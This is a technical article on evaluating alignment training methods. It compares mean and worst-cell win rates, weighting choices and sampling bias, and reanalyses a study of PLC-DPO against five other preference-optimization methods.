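# Worst-case and average performance in the evaluation of alignment training methods

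## Averages, cells and win rates

Alignment training teaches a language model to follow instructions, give the answers people prefer and avoid harmful ones. Researchers who propose a new method usually test it on many combinations of model, training data and test prompts. They tend to report only the average of the resulting table, whereas worst-case evaluation uses the lowest entry. The method with the best average may still have a very low score in one entry, and how much that matters depends on who will use the model and for what.

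### Preference optimization and DPO

Much alignment training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Preference optimization is training on a large collection of such pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that agrees with the recorded preferences. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this procedure is complicated and often unstable, and that a poor reward model can spoil the result.

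Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For every pair it computes two ratios. The ratio for the preferred answer, r₁, is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, divided by the probability that the reference gives to it. The ratio r₂ is the same thing for the rejected answer. Training then pushes down the loss

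loss = −log σ( β (log r₁ − log r₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how tightly the method ties the model to the reference. At the start the model and the reference are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a model that has made the preferred answer ten times likelier and the rejected answer ten times less likely has a loss of 0.49. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

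*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that a model can improve its DPO loss while people come to like its answers less. The training pairs are fixed in advance, so a model may learn to rank the two answers in each pair correctly while shifting probability towards worse answers that appear in no pair. To check whether the answers have improved, researchers therefore need to have the trained model write answers and have a judge compare them.

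### How a judge produces a win rate

A win rate compares the trained model with a baseline, often a model trained with ordinary DPO, on the same test prompts. For each prompt, a judge decides which model's answer is better. The judge can be a person, a language model with written instructions, or a reward model, in which case the answer with the higher score wins. The win rate is the share of prompts the trained model wins, with ties usually counted as half a win. On 500 prompts, 240 wins, 70 ties and 190 losses give a win rate of (240 + 35) / 500, or 55%. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did as well as the baseline.

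Win rates also depend on details of judging that the simple formula leaves out. Language models used as judges can favour an answer for its position, so Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, has its judge see every pair in both orders. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) took 500 Arena-Hard prompts with two models' answers to each, converted the judge's five possible verdicts into numbers from −2 to 2, and averaged the two orders. An average above zero counted as a win, below zero as a loss, and exactly zero as a tie. Arena-Hard's own scoring instead counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as a single win. When Yorke asked the judge, GPT-4.1, for a verdict without reasoning, and also dropped several other instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and the overall score fell by about four points for the same answers. A score of 55 from one judge is therefore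 not necessarily the same result as a 55 from another.

### Four cells with one mean

A win rate is specific to the conditions under which it was measured. Each combination of conditions, such as one base model, one training dataset and one test set, makes one cell of the results table. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares six methods over 57 cells. The example below uses invented figures and only four cells. Two methods, A and B, each train the same base model on each of two datasets, and a judge compares the results with the baseline on two test sets.

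| Training dataset | Test set | Prompts | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | Everyday questions | 900 | 56 | 70 |
| Dataset 1 | Medical questions | 100 | 54 | 65 |
| Dataset 2 | Everyday questions | 900 | 55 | 60 |
| Dataset 2 | Medical questions | 100 | 55 | 25 |
| Mean of the four cells | | | 55 | 55 |

Both methods have a mean win rate of 55. Method A is slightly better than the baseline in every cell. Method B is much better than the baseline in three cells but loses to it about 75% of the time in the fourth. A developer who used Method B with Dataset 2 and deployed the model in a clinic would have done better to keep the baseline, but could not have known this from the mean. The worst-cell win rates, 54 for A and 25 for B, show this problem but not that B is well ahead of A in the other three cells.

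### The choice of weights

Even with the same cell results, the ranking of the two methods depends on how the cells are weighted, a choice authors seldom discuss. The methods tie at 55 when each cell has equal weight. If each prompt has equal weight instead, the everyday questions count nine times as much as the medical ones, and method A scores 55.4 and method B 63.0. For someone who expects nine medical questions for every everyday one, and might use either dataset, A scores 54.6 and B 47.0.

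Another option is to weight each training dataset equally. This changes nothing in the toy table, because each dataset has two cells, but real tables are rarely so even. In the 57-cell table, one dataset supplies 21 cells and another supplies seven, so an average over cells gives the first three times as much weight as the second.

Such reversals also occur in published results. Cho and colleagues tested their own method, PLC-DPO, and an earlier one, ROPO, on seven test sets with the small model Phi-2. Both methods try to limit the damage from wrongly labelled preference pairs. ROPO leads by 60.0 to 59.4 if each test set counts equally, but PLC-DPO leads by 57.3 to 57.1 if each prompt counts equally. The second calculation assumes test sets of 2,000, 805 and 80 prompts, sizes that fit the published percentages. ROPO's lead under the first weighting comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts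 and where ROPO is ahead by the equivalent of six or seven answers. Both overall gaps are under one point and could easily be chance, but an author who chose the weighting after seeing the results could have put either method first.

In some rankings, nobody chooses how much weight each kind of prompt gets. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, so the weights depend on what visitors happen to ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 135,000 of these votes, on 53 models, by the topic of the prompt. Programming and related subjects made up roughly 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those. The model minimax-m1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20,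 but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis, so the overall ranking was a poor guide for a company that wants a model to clean up spreadsheets.

Some rankings barely change under new weights. *GENEB* (2026) tests 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Weighting by task and weighting by category produce almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean identical. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models on financial tasks by the mean of nine measures. Dropping any one measure, or replacing the mean with the median, leaves the order nearly intact and the top three unchanged. Weights seem likely to matter most when models have similar averages but different strengths. This will often be true of rival training methods applied to the same base model, so their averages are worth recomputing under more than one weighting.

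### The worst cell as the least favourable average

Averages with different weights have a simple relation to the worst cell. Write w₁, …, wₙ for the win rates in the n cells and m for the lowest of them. Let p₁, …, pₙ be any weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ ≥ p₁m + … + pₙm = m,

with equality when all the weight falls on the worst cell.

The inequality holds because no cell is below m. The worst-cell win rate is therefore the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce. In the toy table, method A's average is at least 54 whatever the weights, while method B's is never above 70 and can fall to 25.

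The minimum is useful to a developer who knows that the model will face some mixture of the tested kinds of prompt but doesn't know the proportions, because the win rate on any such mixture cannot fall below that of the worst cell. The overall win rate is an average of the win rates on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is, a property that Zhang and Ranganath build into their definition of a sound evaluation. For the version of method B trained on Dataset 2, an even split of everyday and medical questions gives a win rate of 42.5, halfway between 60 and 25. When cells differ in training dataset or base model, the weights are how likely the developer is to end up with each, and the expected win rate also cannot fall below that of the worst cell.

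The guarantee covers only mixtures of the tested cells, so a table without any Swahili prompts offers no floor for Swahili. It also doesn't cover every subset of a cell, because each cell is itself an average. Method A's 54 on medical questions could include a group of questions about drug doses on which it loses most of the time, and a user who asked only about doses would get a win rate below the supposed floor. Because the guarantee is relative to the baseline, a method can beat a bad baseline in every cell and still be bad. The guarantee also applies to true win rates, whereas a published minimum comes from a limited number of prompts and is partly due to chance.

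The minimum is too pessimistic for a developer who knows something about the mixture. If at most a fifth of the use of method B could fall in its worst cell, the lowest possible average is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 60 = 53, which is well above method B's minimum of 25 and just below method A's minimum of 54.

### The case against aggregates and the case for them

The best-known general criticism of single summary figures in AI is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science* by Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023). They argue that aggregate metrics make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the results on individual test items that others would need to work this out. They point out that in fields such as driving and medical diagnosis, people need to know where a system fails before they can decide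 where it is safe to use.

Burnell and colleagues give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown by Buolamwini and Gebru showed that it was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and about lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. With 10% errors overall, a group with an error rate of 34.5% can make up at most 29% of the test, and the smaller its share, the less its errors affect the total. Burnell and colleagues add that if the test were repeated with only light-skinned faces, accuracy would rise sharply even though the program had not changed. An aggregate score depends on both the system and the choice of test items, and a reader cannot separate the two without a breakdown.

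They make a related point about how averages weight tasks. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, averages over tasks, so understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. Probably no one would defend those weights if asked.

Alignment research has a case similar to the face example. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The pooled results showed no sign of this, but splitting them by context showed that bias worsened significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

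Burnell and colleagues recommend breakdowns but acknowledge their drawbacks. Labelling test items takes work, and splitting the data into small subsets makes it easy to mistake noise for a failure, particularly if one looks at many subsets and reports the worst.

There is also a good theoretical argument for the average. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only one family of scores respects both the judge's preferences and how often each kind of prompt occurs. Every score in that family is an average, either the plain win rate or the win rate after rescaling the preference probabilities. The worst-cell win rate does not meet both conditions. For the half-and-half mixture above, it gives 25%, although the model would win 42.5% of the time. If the test has the same proportions of prompts as real use, the average correctly measures how often users will prefer the new model. For most published averages,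 nobody has checked whether the proportions match.

Averages also cancel noise. Yorke ran the same judge with the same instructions on the same answers three times. Between runs, the overall score moved by about one point, while an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. An average over several hundred prompts can therefore support a comparison of two systems even when the individual verdicts are too unstable to rely on. It is much weaker evidence for a model's place in a long ranking. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in the three runs because several of its neighbours were within about two points of each other.

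## Six training methods compared over 57 cells

In August 2026, Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other methods meant to handle faulty preference data. They report that PLC-DPO has the best mean win rate over 57 cells and that its worst-cell result is the second best of the six. They also publish every method's result in every cell, so anyone can check how much the mean and worst-cell results depend on particular datasets, models and test sets.

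### How PLC-DPO works

DPO treats every recorded preference as correct, but many are doubtful. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to score the answers in five public preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the preferred answer had the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of these mismatches are probably the reward model's errors, but every wrong label pushes a DPO-trained model in the wrong direction.

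PLC-DPO allows for three possibilities. The label may be right (clean), the wrong way round (flipped), or the two answers may be too close for the pair to teach anything (tied). The method starts from the quantity inside the DPO loss, m = β(log r₁ − log r₂), which is large when the model in training already leans towards the preferred answer. It subtracts a running average of recent values of m and divides by their standard deviation to get z. Each possibility then receives a score:

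clean: z / 0.55  flipped: −z / 0.55  tied: −|z| / 1.15

The method adds constants for the starting weights to these scores, then applies a softmax to get three weights that sum to 1. If the constants are equal, a pair with z = −1 gets a weight of 0.91 for flipped, 0.06 for tied and 0.02 for clean. The clean part of the loss is ordinary DPO, the flipped part is DPO with the two answers swapped, and the tied part penalises a strong preference in either direction. Training uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of steps. After that, the corrected loss can make up at most 85% of the total, and less when the three weights are nearly even.

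PLC-DPO measures z from the average, so it can treat a pair as flipped even when the model agrees with its label, if the agreement is weaker than usual. The flip weights also don't reliably identify wrong labels. When Cho and colleagues swapped the labels of 5% of pairs, the swapped pairs had a lower average flip weight (0.07) than the untouched ones (0.28). When they swapped 20% in another test, the swapped pairs had the higher average (0.47 against 0.20). The flip option still seems to improve the final model. Removing it lowered a small Qwen model's average win rate over four test sets from 59.0 to 51.6.

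### The other methods

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each label is correct from the probability p that the recorded order is right, according to the model in training, and the reliability η of the person or system that supplied the label. The estimate is pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)). If η is 0.8 and p is 0.3, the label has a 63% chance of being correct, and RE-PO weights the recorded and reversed orders accordingly.

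ROPO (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discards a chosen share of the pairs, those with the highest loss, and weakens the updates from pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) introduces γ-PO, which sets a separate target for each pair for how far the preferred answer should be ahead of the other. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr.DPO, which limits the damage from unreliable pairs using distributionally robust optimization, a way of preparing for data that differ from the training sample. The remaining method is listed as "rDPO", which could refer to either of two quite different methods.

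### The design

Cho and colleagues use three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and four training datasets. UltraFeedback derives its preferences from ratings of the answers. HH-Golden takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, an older collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, but its preferred answers are better. Nectar-60k is a sample of 60,000 pairs from a larger dataset, and ORPO-mix-40k is a community mixture. Cho and colleagues describe Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k as comparatively clean, although Djuhera and colleagues found about as many doubtful labels in an ORPO mixture as in UltraFeedback.

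For each combination of base model and dataset, they trained one model with each method and one with ordinary DPO, all from the same starting point and for one pass over the data. Each method's model and the DPO baseline trained on the same data then answered prompts from up to seven test sets, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the better answer.

The 57 cells of each method come from only ten trained models, each tested several times, so one unlucky training run can affect up to seven cells. The win rates also do not show which dataset produces the best models, because a method can score 75 on HH-Golden and 50 on Nectar only because DPO does badly on HH-Golden.

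### Means and worst cells

| Method | Mean | Worst cell | Where the worst cell occurs (training dataset, base model, test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5 | 41.2 | Nectar, Qwen, MT-Bench |
| rDPO | 55.5 | 36.9 | UltraFeedback, Llama, Vicuna; UltraFeedback, Mistral, MT-Bench |
| Dr.DPO | 50.3 | 37.6 | UltraFeedback, Qwen, HH-RLHF |
| γ-PO | 49.7 | 42.5 | HH-Golden, Llama, HH-RLHF; Nectar, Qwen, Vicuna |
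| RE-PO | 49.2 | 36.5 | UltraFeedback, Qwen, HH-RLHF |
| ROPO | 46.7 | 12.7 | Nectar, Qwen, HH-RLHF |

PLC-DPO is five points ahead of γ-PO on the mean and slightly behind it on the worst cell, though the worst-cell difference may well be due to chance. γ-PO does well on the worst cell largely because it differs so little from DPO. Its win rate against DPO is between 45 and 55 in 51 of the 57 cells. DPO compared with itself would score 50 in every cell, giving it a higher minimum than any of the six methods. A high minimum is therefore impressive only if the method also improves on DPO in some cells.

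The means for each training dataset look quite different from the overall means. The last column is recalculated from the published cells.

| Method | UltraFeedback (21 cells) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All except HH-Golden (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 55.6 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 47.1 |
| Dr.DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
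| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 49.5 |

rDPO comes second overall but averages below 50 on three of the four datasets. Its place depends entirely on HH-Golden, and without those 15 cells it drops to last. A developer with any of the other three datasets would, on average, have done better with ordinary DPO. The overall figure of 55.5 is more than six points away from rDPO's mean on every one of the datasets.

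Some of the HH-Golden results are odd. With Mistral as the base model and HH-RLHF prompts as the test, PLC-DPO wins 99.4% of the time and rDPO 98.9%, while the other four methods score between 48.8% and 52.0%. Win rates this close to 100% suggest that the DPO baseline failed in some basic way and that the other four methods failed in the same way. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably show what happened, but the paper does not discuss this cell.

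PLC-DPO also gains a lot from HH-Golden, but it still leads by about six points when that dataset is excluded. Its lead depends more on UltraFeedback. Over the 36 cells from the other three datasets, rDPO is ahead by 61.3 to 60.4. Cho and colleagues also used UltraFeedback to compare three presets of PLC-DPO's settings, then used the most aggressive preset throughout. For the other recent methods, they followed published settings. This difference may have given PLC-DPO some advantage on UltraFeedback, but probably not a decisive one, because all 24 settings tried in a separate test beat DPO.

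Even on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO leads ROPO only because of the HH-RLHF test prompts. It averages 60.7 to ROPO's 59.6, but without those prompts ROPO leads 60.5 to 60.2. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO averages about the same as DPO, so the averages give a developer with similar data little reason to switch from DPO to PLC-DPO.

Individual cells can show real changes even when their mean is near 50. PLC-DPO's cells on Nectar range from 41.2 to 59.7. Djuhera and colleagues found a clearer case with ordinary benchmark scores. After they trained a Llama model on preference pairs about programming, its average over 14 benchmarks went from 50.1 to 50.2. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while its score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. A Qwen model trained on the same pairs also improved at programming, by about 12 points, but did not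 get worse on ARC-C. Whether a dataset lowers scores on other tasks can therefore depend on the base model, and averaging over models would hide that too.

### ROPO's failure on Nectar

ROPO has the lowest mean and by far the lowest worst-cell score, but it is a close second on UltraFeedback. Liang and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback and two other datasets, and reported that it significantly outperformed existing methods. Cho and colleagues' results agree where the two studies overlap, with ROPO averaging 59.1 when Mistral is trained on UltraFeedback. ROPO's failures occur on datasets that Liang and colleagues did not test.

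They are also concentrated in one base model. On Nectar, ROPO averages 26.0 with Qwen, 36.3 with Mistral and 48.3 with Llama. Over all datasets, its mean is 41.3 in the 28 Qwen cells and 51.9 in the other 29. Both the overall mean of 46.7 and the worst cell of 12.7 would mislead someone planning to train a Llama model.

It is not clear why ROPO does so badly there. ROPO discards the pairs with the highest loss, which makes sense when many labels are wrong, but on cleaner data this removes good examples, possibly the most informative ones. The settings shared by all the methods may also suit ROPO poorly. The 12.7 comes from one implementation and one trained model, so it would be worth doing a second run before concluding that ROPO is unsafe to use with Nectar.

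A further experiment supports the idea that ROPO is better suited to noisy data, and shows how much the scores depend on the baseline. Cho and colleagues swapped some of the labels in Nectar and retrained Qwen with every method, including ordinary DPO. On three test sets, ROPO's mean rose from 25.9 with the original labels to 56.5 with 20% swapped and 69.3 with 30%. PLC-DPO's rose from 50.0 to 56.5 and 72.3. Worse labels are unlikely to have made the ROPO model that much better, so most of the rise presumably comes from a worse DPO model, and a reader who saw only the 69.3 could mistake it for a sign of a good model.

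RE-PO's published gains may also not carry over to other set-ups. Cao and colleagues report that it improves win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points for Mistral and Llama 3 models. In the 57-cell table, RE-PO trained on UltraFeedback scores 47.3 on the same test set with Mistral and 49.0 with Llama, slightly worse than DPO. This is a reason to be careful with gains measured in a single set-up, though it is not a failed replication, because the two studies use different judges and training set-ups.

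### Which method is rDPO?

In their list of baselines, Cho and colleagues cite Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, as the source of rDPO. That paper is about a different problem. Models trained with DPO tend to write very long answers, and Park and colleagues' method, which they call R-DPO, adds a term for length to the DPO loss:

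loss = −log σ( β(log r₁ − log r₂) + α(length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer) )

When α is positive, the model learns less from pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. The formula does not account for wrong labels.

The method usually called rDPO, for "robust DPO", comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. Cao and colleagues also use the name for this method. It assumes that a known share ε of the labels is the wrong way round, and replaces the DPO loss L with

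[ (1 − ε) L(recorded order) − ε L(reversed order) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the DPO loss for a pair is 0.30 in the correct order and 1.35 in the wrong order, and that ε is 0.2. If the label is right, the new loss is (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.35) / 0.6 = −0.05. If the label is wrong, it is (0.8 × 1.35 − 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.6 = 1.70. If ε is accurate, the label is right 80% of the time, so the average new loss is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30, the same as the DPO loss with the correct label.

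Cho and colleagues do not specify which of the two they ran. They call all six methods robust objectives and cite Chowdhury's paper elsewhere when they discuss noisy labels, which suggests robust DPO. But they give neither a value of ε nor a length penalty, and their results under added noise suggest the other method. When they swapped 30% of the labels for a small Qwen model, rDPO's win rate on the Vicuna prompts was 26.9, the lowest of the six. This would be surprising for a method designed to correct swapped labels, unless ε was badly chosen. Readers therefore cannot identify with confidence the method that ranked second on the overall mean, and a wrong guess would mean adopting a length penalty in place of a noise correction, or the reverse.

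### The cells that are missing

Four datasets, three base models and seven test sets make 84 possible cells, and the table has 57. Of the 27 missing cells, 14 are for ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues tried only with Qwen. Another seven are for Nectar and six for HH-Golden, where they did not test the Llama and Mistral models on AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct or MT-Bench. Qwen therefore accounts for 28 of the 57 cells. Cho and colleagues do not explain how they chose which cells to run.

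If the missing cells resembled the others from the same dataset, the mean over the full table would be about 58.9 for PLC-DPO and 55.4 for rDPO, and the order of the six methods would stay the same. Worst cells are harder to project, since adding cells can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. PLC-DPO's worst result is on MT-Bench after training on Nectar, one of the tests missing for Llama and Mistral.

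The table also leaves out the two smaller models from the paper's main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, both trained on UltraFeedback. PLC-DPO has less of an advantage on these models. On Phi-2, it is narrowly behind ROPO when each test set has equal weight. On the small Qwen model, it averages 54.2 against 53.4 for RE-PO, but its MT-Bench score of 42.5 is the lowest of the nine trained methods. Adding the 14 cells from these two models to the 57 would lower PLC-DPO's mean to 59.8 and rDPO's to 54.2, and leave PLC-DPO's minimum at 41.2.

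The larger table's omission of RSO, a method that uses rejection sampling to improve its training data, is more serious. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback, RSO averages 58.1, close to ROPO's 59.3 and far above the 50.1 of γ-PO, the next best of the methods in the larger table. Second place in that table therefore means second among six selected methods that exclude one of the strongest rivals.

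The paper gives only means for a fifth training dataset, the original HH-RLHF. PLC-DPO's mean there is 56.5, against 53.1 for ROPO, so leaving this dataset out does not favor PLC-DPO. Without the individual cell values, nobody can calculate a minimum or check the mean.

The published means contain at least one inconsistency. The table that compares training datasets for Qwen gives PLC-DPO means of 50.0 on Nectar and 50.9 on ORPO-mix, but the seven cells for each dataset average 48.4 and 50.2. The published figures match the averages over just three test sets (AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback and Vicuna), while the other methods' figures match the averages over all seven. This looks like a small mistake, but it turns a slight loss to DPO on Nectar into a draw.

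### Small test sets and a second judge

When every cell counts equally, one of the 80 Vicuna prompts has as much weight as 25 of the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The ten Vicuna cells make up almost 18% of each method's mean but contain fewer than 2% of the judgments. If every prompt counts equally instead, PLC-DPO's mean is 60.2 and rDPO's is 56.2, which reduces PLC-DPO's lead from 5.0 points to 4.0. This again assumes 805 prompts for Evol-Instruct. Small test sets also affect the minimum, since four of the eight worst cells in the first table come from test sets with 80 prompts.

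A single reward model judged nearly all the results. To check it, Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial language model, compare answers from Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback. They used 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and all 80 Vicuna prompts, and put the answers in random order.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Claude | Vicuna, reward model | Vicuna, Claude |
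|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 61.4 | 56.75 | 76.9 | 61.25 |
| ROPO | 58.9 | 56.50 | 71.9 | 55.00 |
| γ-PO | 51.4 | 51.25 | 51.2 | 52.50 |
| rDPO | 48.8 | 51.00 | 55.0 | 48.75 |

PLC-DPO comes first with both judges, which is somewhat reassuring, but its advantage is much smaller with Claude. On Vicuna it falls from 27 points above parity to 11, and on AlpacaEval 2 the gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO is a quarter of a point, or half a win in 200 prompts. rDPO and γ-PO swap places on Vicuna. The check leaves out Dr.DPO and RE-PO and covers only two of the 57 cells, neither from HH-Golden or Nectar. The results that most affect the ranking, rDPO's 78.9 on HH-Golden and ROPO's 34.6 on Nectar, were scored only by the reward model.

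Agreement between the judges would also be less convincing if both favoured long answers. Park and colleagues found that ordinary DPO made a model's answers about twice as long on average, and they cite earlier evidence that GPT-4 prefers longer answers when used as a judge. The cell tables do not give answer lengths, so they cannot show how much of any method's advantage over DPO comes from the length of its answers.

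## How much of a worst-cell win rate is chance

A published win rate is an estimate, and another set of prompts or another training run would have given a slightly different number. These errors mostly cancel in an average over many cells, but not in a minimum, because the lowest-scoring cell is often one in which the error happened to be negative. A worst-cell win rate therefore tends to be lower than the method's true win rate in its worst cell. The gap depends on the number of cells and the number of prompts in each.

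### Why the lowest result is too low

Suppose a method is exactly as good as the baseline in two cells, so both true win rates are 50%. Each measured win rate is about as likely to be above 50% as below it. The worst-cell win rate, which is the lower of the two, is above 50% only if both are, and this happens about a quarter of the time. The worst-cell win rate is therefore below 50% on average, even though both true win rates are 50%.

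The same argument works for any number of cells. If the measured win rates are ŵ₁, …, ŵₙ and cell k has the lowest true win rate, wₖ, then the measured minimum cannot be higher than ŵₖ, which is one of the measured rates. Over many repetitions of the experiment, ŵₖ averages wₖ, so the measured minimum averages wₖ or less. The two averages are equal only if no other cell ever measures lower than cell k. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because the minimum is a concave function.

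In *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators*, Rajkumar (2022) discusses the same bias in a measure of fairness in hiring, the success rate of the least successful group of applicants divided by that of the most successful. The bias matters most when several groups are nearly tied. If one group is clearly below the others, it comes out lowest almost every time and the minimum behaves like any other estimate. If the groups are equal, more data reduce the bias and the random error at the same rate, so the bias never becomes negligible by comparison. In simulations with a million applications, the estimates formed a symmetrical bell curve when two groups had success rates of 5% and 10%, but were lopsided when both rates were 10%, because the estimated ratio cannot exceed its true value of 1. Tables of alignment methods often resemble the second case, since many methods score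 close to 50 in many cells.

The random error in a win rate shrinks as the number of prompts grows. For a true win rate of 50% and n prompts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). That is 5.6 percentage points for 80 prompts, 1.8 for 805 and 1.1 for 2,000, or slightly less if there are ties. A measured win rate falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. A method that equals the baseline can therefore score 40% or 60% on 80 prompts by chance.

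If several cells all have a true win rate of 50 and independent errors of the same size, their minimum averages 1.03 standard errors below 50 for four cells, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.30 for 57. In points, this gives the following average minimum:

| Number of cells | 80 prompts each | 805 prompts each | 2,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 44.2 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 40.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
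| 57 | 37.1 | 45.9 | 47.4 |

Researchers who test a method on sixteen small cells instead of four should expect its worst result to drop by about four points, even if the method is equally good everywhere.

### The worst cells of the six methods

In Cho and colleagues' 57-cell table, 16 cells use 80 prompts, 32 use 805 and 9 use 2,000, again treating Evol-Instruct as having 805. If a method were exactly as good as DPO in every cell, its lowest win rate would average about 40%, almost entirely because of the 80-prompt cells. Nine times out of ten, its lowest win rate would fall between 35% and 45%.

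PLC-DPO's worst result, 41.2, is equivalent to 33 wins out of 80, and γ-PO's 42.5 on Vicuna is equivalent to 34. The top two methods on worst-cell win rate therefore differ by one prompt, and both scores are about what a method identical to DPO would get.

γ-PO also scores 42.5 in a second cell, where the test set has 805 prompts, and there the result means much more. It is 4.3 standard errors below 50, while PLC-DPO's 41.2 is only 1.6 below. The lower of the two minima is thus the weaker evidence of a real loss. The next table gives the same figures for all six methods, using the standard error at 50%, and adds the minimum over the 41 cells with at least 805 prompts.

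| Method | Worst of 57 cells | Prompts in that cell | Standard errors below 50 | Worst of the 41 larger cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | 42.5 (twice) | 80; 805 | 1.3; 4.3 | 42.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 41.2 | 80 | 1.6 | 47.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 37.6 | 805 | 7.0 | 37.6 |
| rDPO | 36.9 (twice) | 80; 80 | 2.3; 2.3 | 43.1 |
| RE-PO | 36.5 | 805 | 7.7 | 36.5 |
| ROPO | 12.7 | 805 | 21 | 12.7 |

Without the small test sets, PLC-DPO moves from second place to first, almost five points ahead of γ-PO, and rDPO moves from fourth to second. A method equal to DPO would have an average minimum of about 46 over these 41 cells, so PLC-DPO's 47.3 is no sign that it really loses to DPO anywhere. The worst-cell case for PLC-DPO is stronger than Cho and colleagues claimed. But leaving out small test sets such as MT-Bench could hide a real weakness. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations, and a method that handled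 second turns badly might do poorly only there.

Chance in the sampling of prompts could explain rDPO's worst-cell win rate of 36.9. ROPO's 12.7 is much too low for chance to be a plausible explanation, and so are the worst win rates of RE-PO and Dr.DPO.

Chance affects the mean much less. If the errors are independent, the choice of prompts gives the mean of the 57 cells a standard error of about 0.4 points, compared with a typical variation of about 3 points in the minimum. PLC-DPO's five-point lead on the mean is therefore not due to chance in the choice of prompts, although it may depend on the models that Cho and colleagues trained.

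### Cells that share a baseline

The calculations so far treat errors in different cells as independent, but they are not. For a given base model and dataset, all six methods are compared with the same DPO model. If that model happens to write unusually good answers to one set of prompts, all six win rates drop together.

The DPO model may have been unusually good or lucky on MT-Bench after training on ORPO-mix, where all six methods lose to it, with win rates from 40.0 to 49.4. If the six results were independent coin tosses, all six would be losses one time in 64. The other test sets give mixed evidence about whether the DPO model was better or just lucky. All six methods also score below 50 on the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, though mostly by a point or two, but none does on Vicuna. Perhaps the DPO model was slightly better than usual and also lucky on MT-Bench.

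RE-PO and Dr.DPO have their worst results in the same cell, the HH-RLHF prompts after training Qwen on UltraFeedback. Five of the six methods lose to the DPO baseline there. With 805 prompts, luck with the prompts is not a serious explanation, but a single strong DPO run could explain both methods' poor results.

When two methods answer the same prompts and are compared with the same baseline DPO answers, their win rates share some error, so the difference between the rates is usually more reliable than the two standard errors suggest. Calculating how much more reliable requires knowing which prompts each method won, and the published tables don't show this.

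The cells of one method are similarly dependent, since up to seven of them come from the same pair of trained models. When errors are correlated, the minimum of many cells is less extreme than it would be if the cells were independent. The expected minimum of 40 may therefore be slightly too low if we consider only the prompts, but differences between training runs have the opposite effect.

### Variation between training runs

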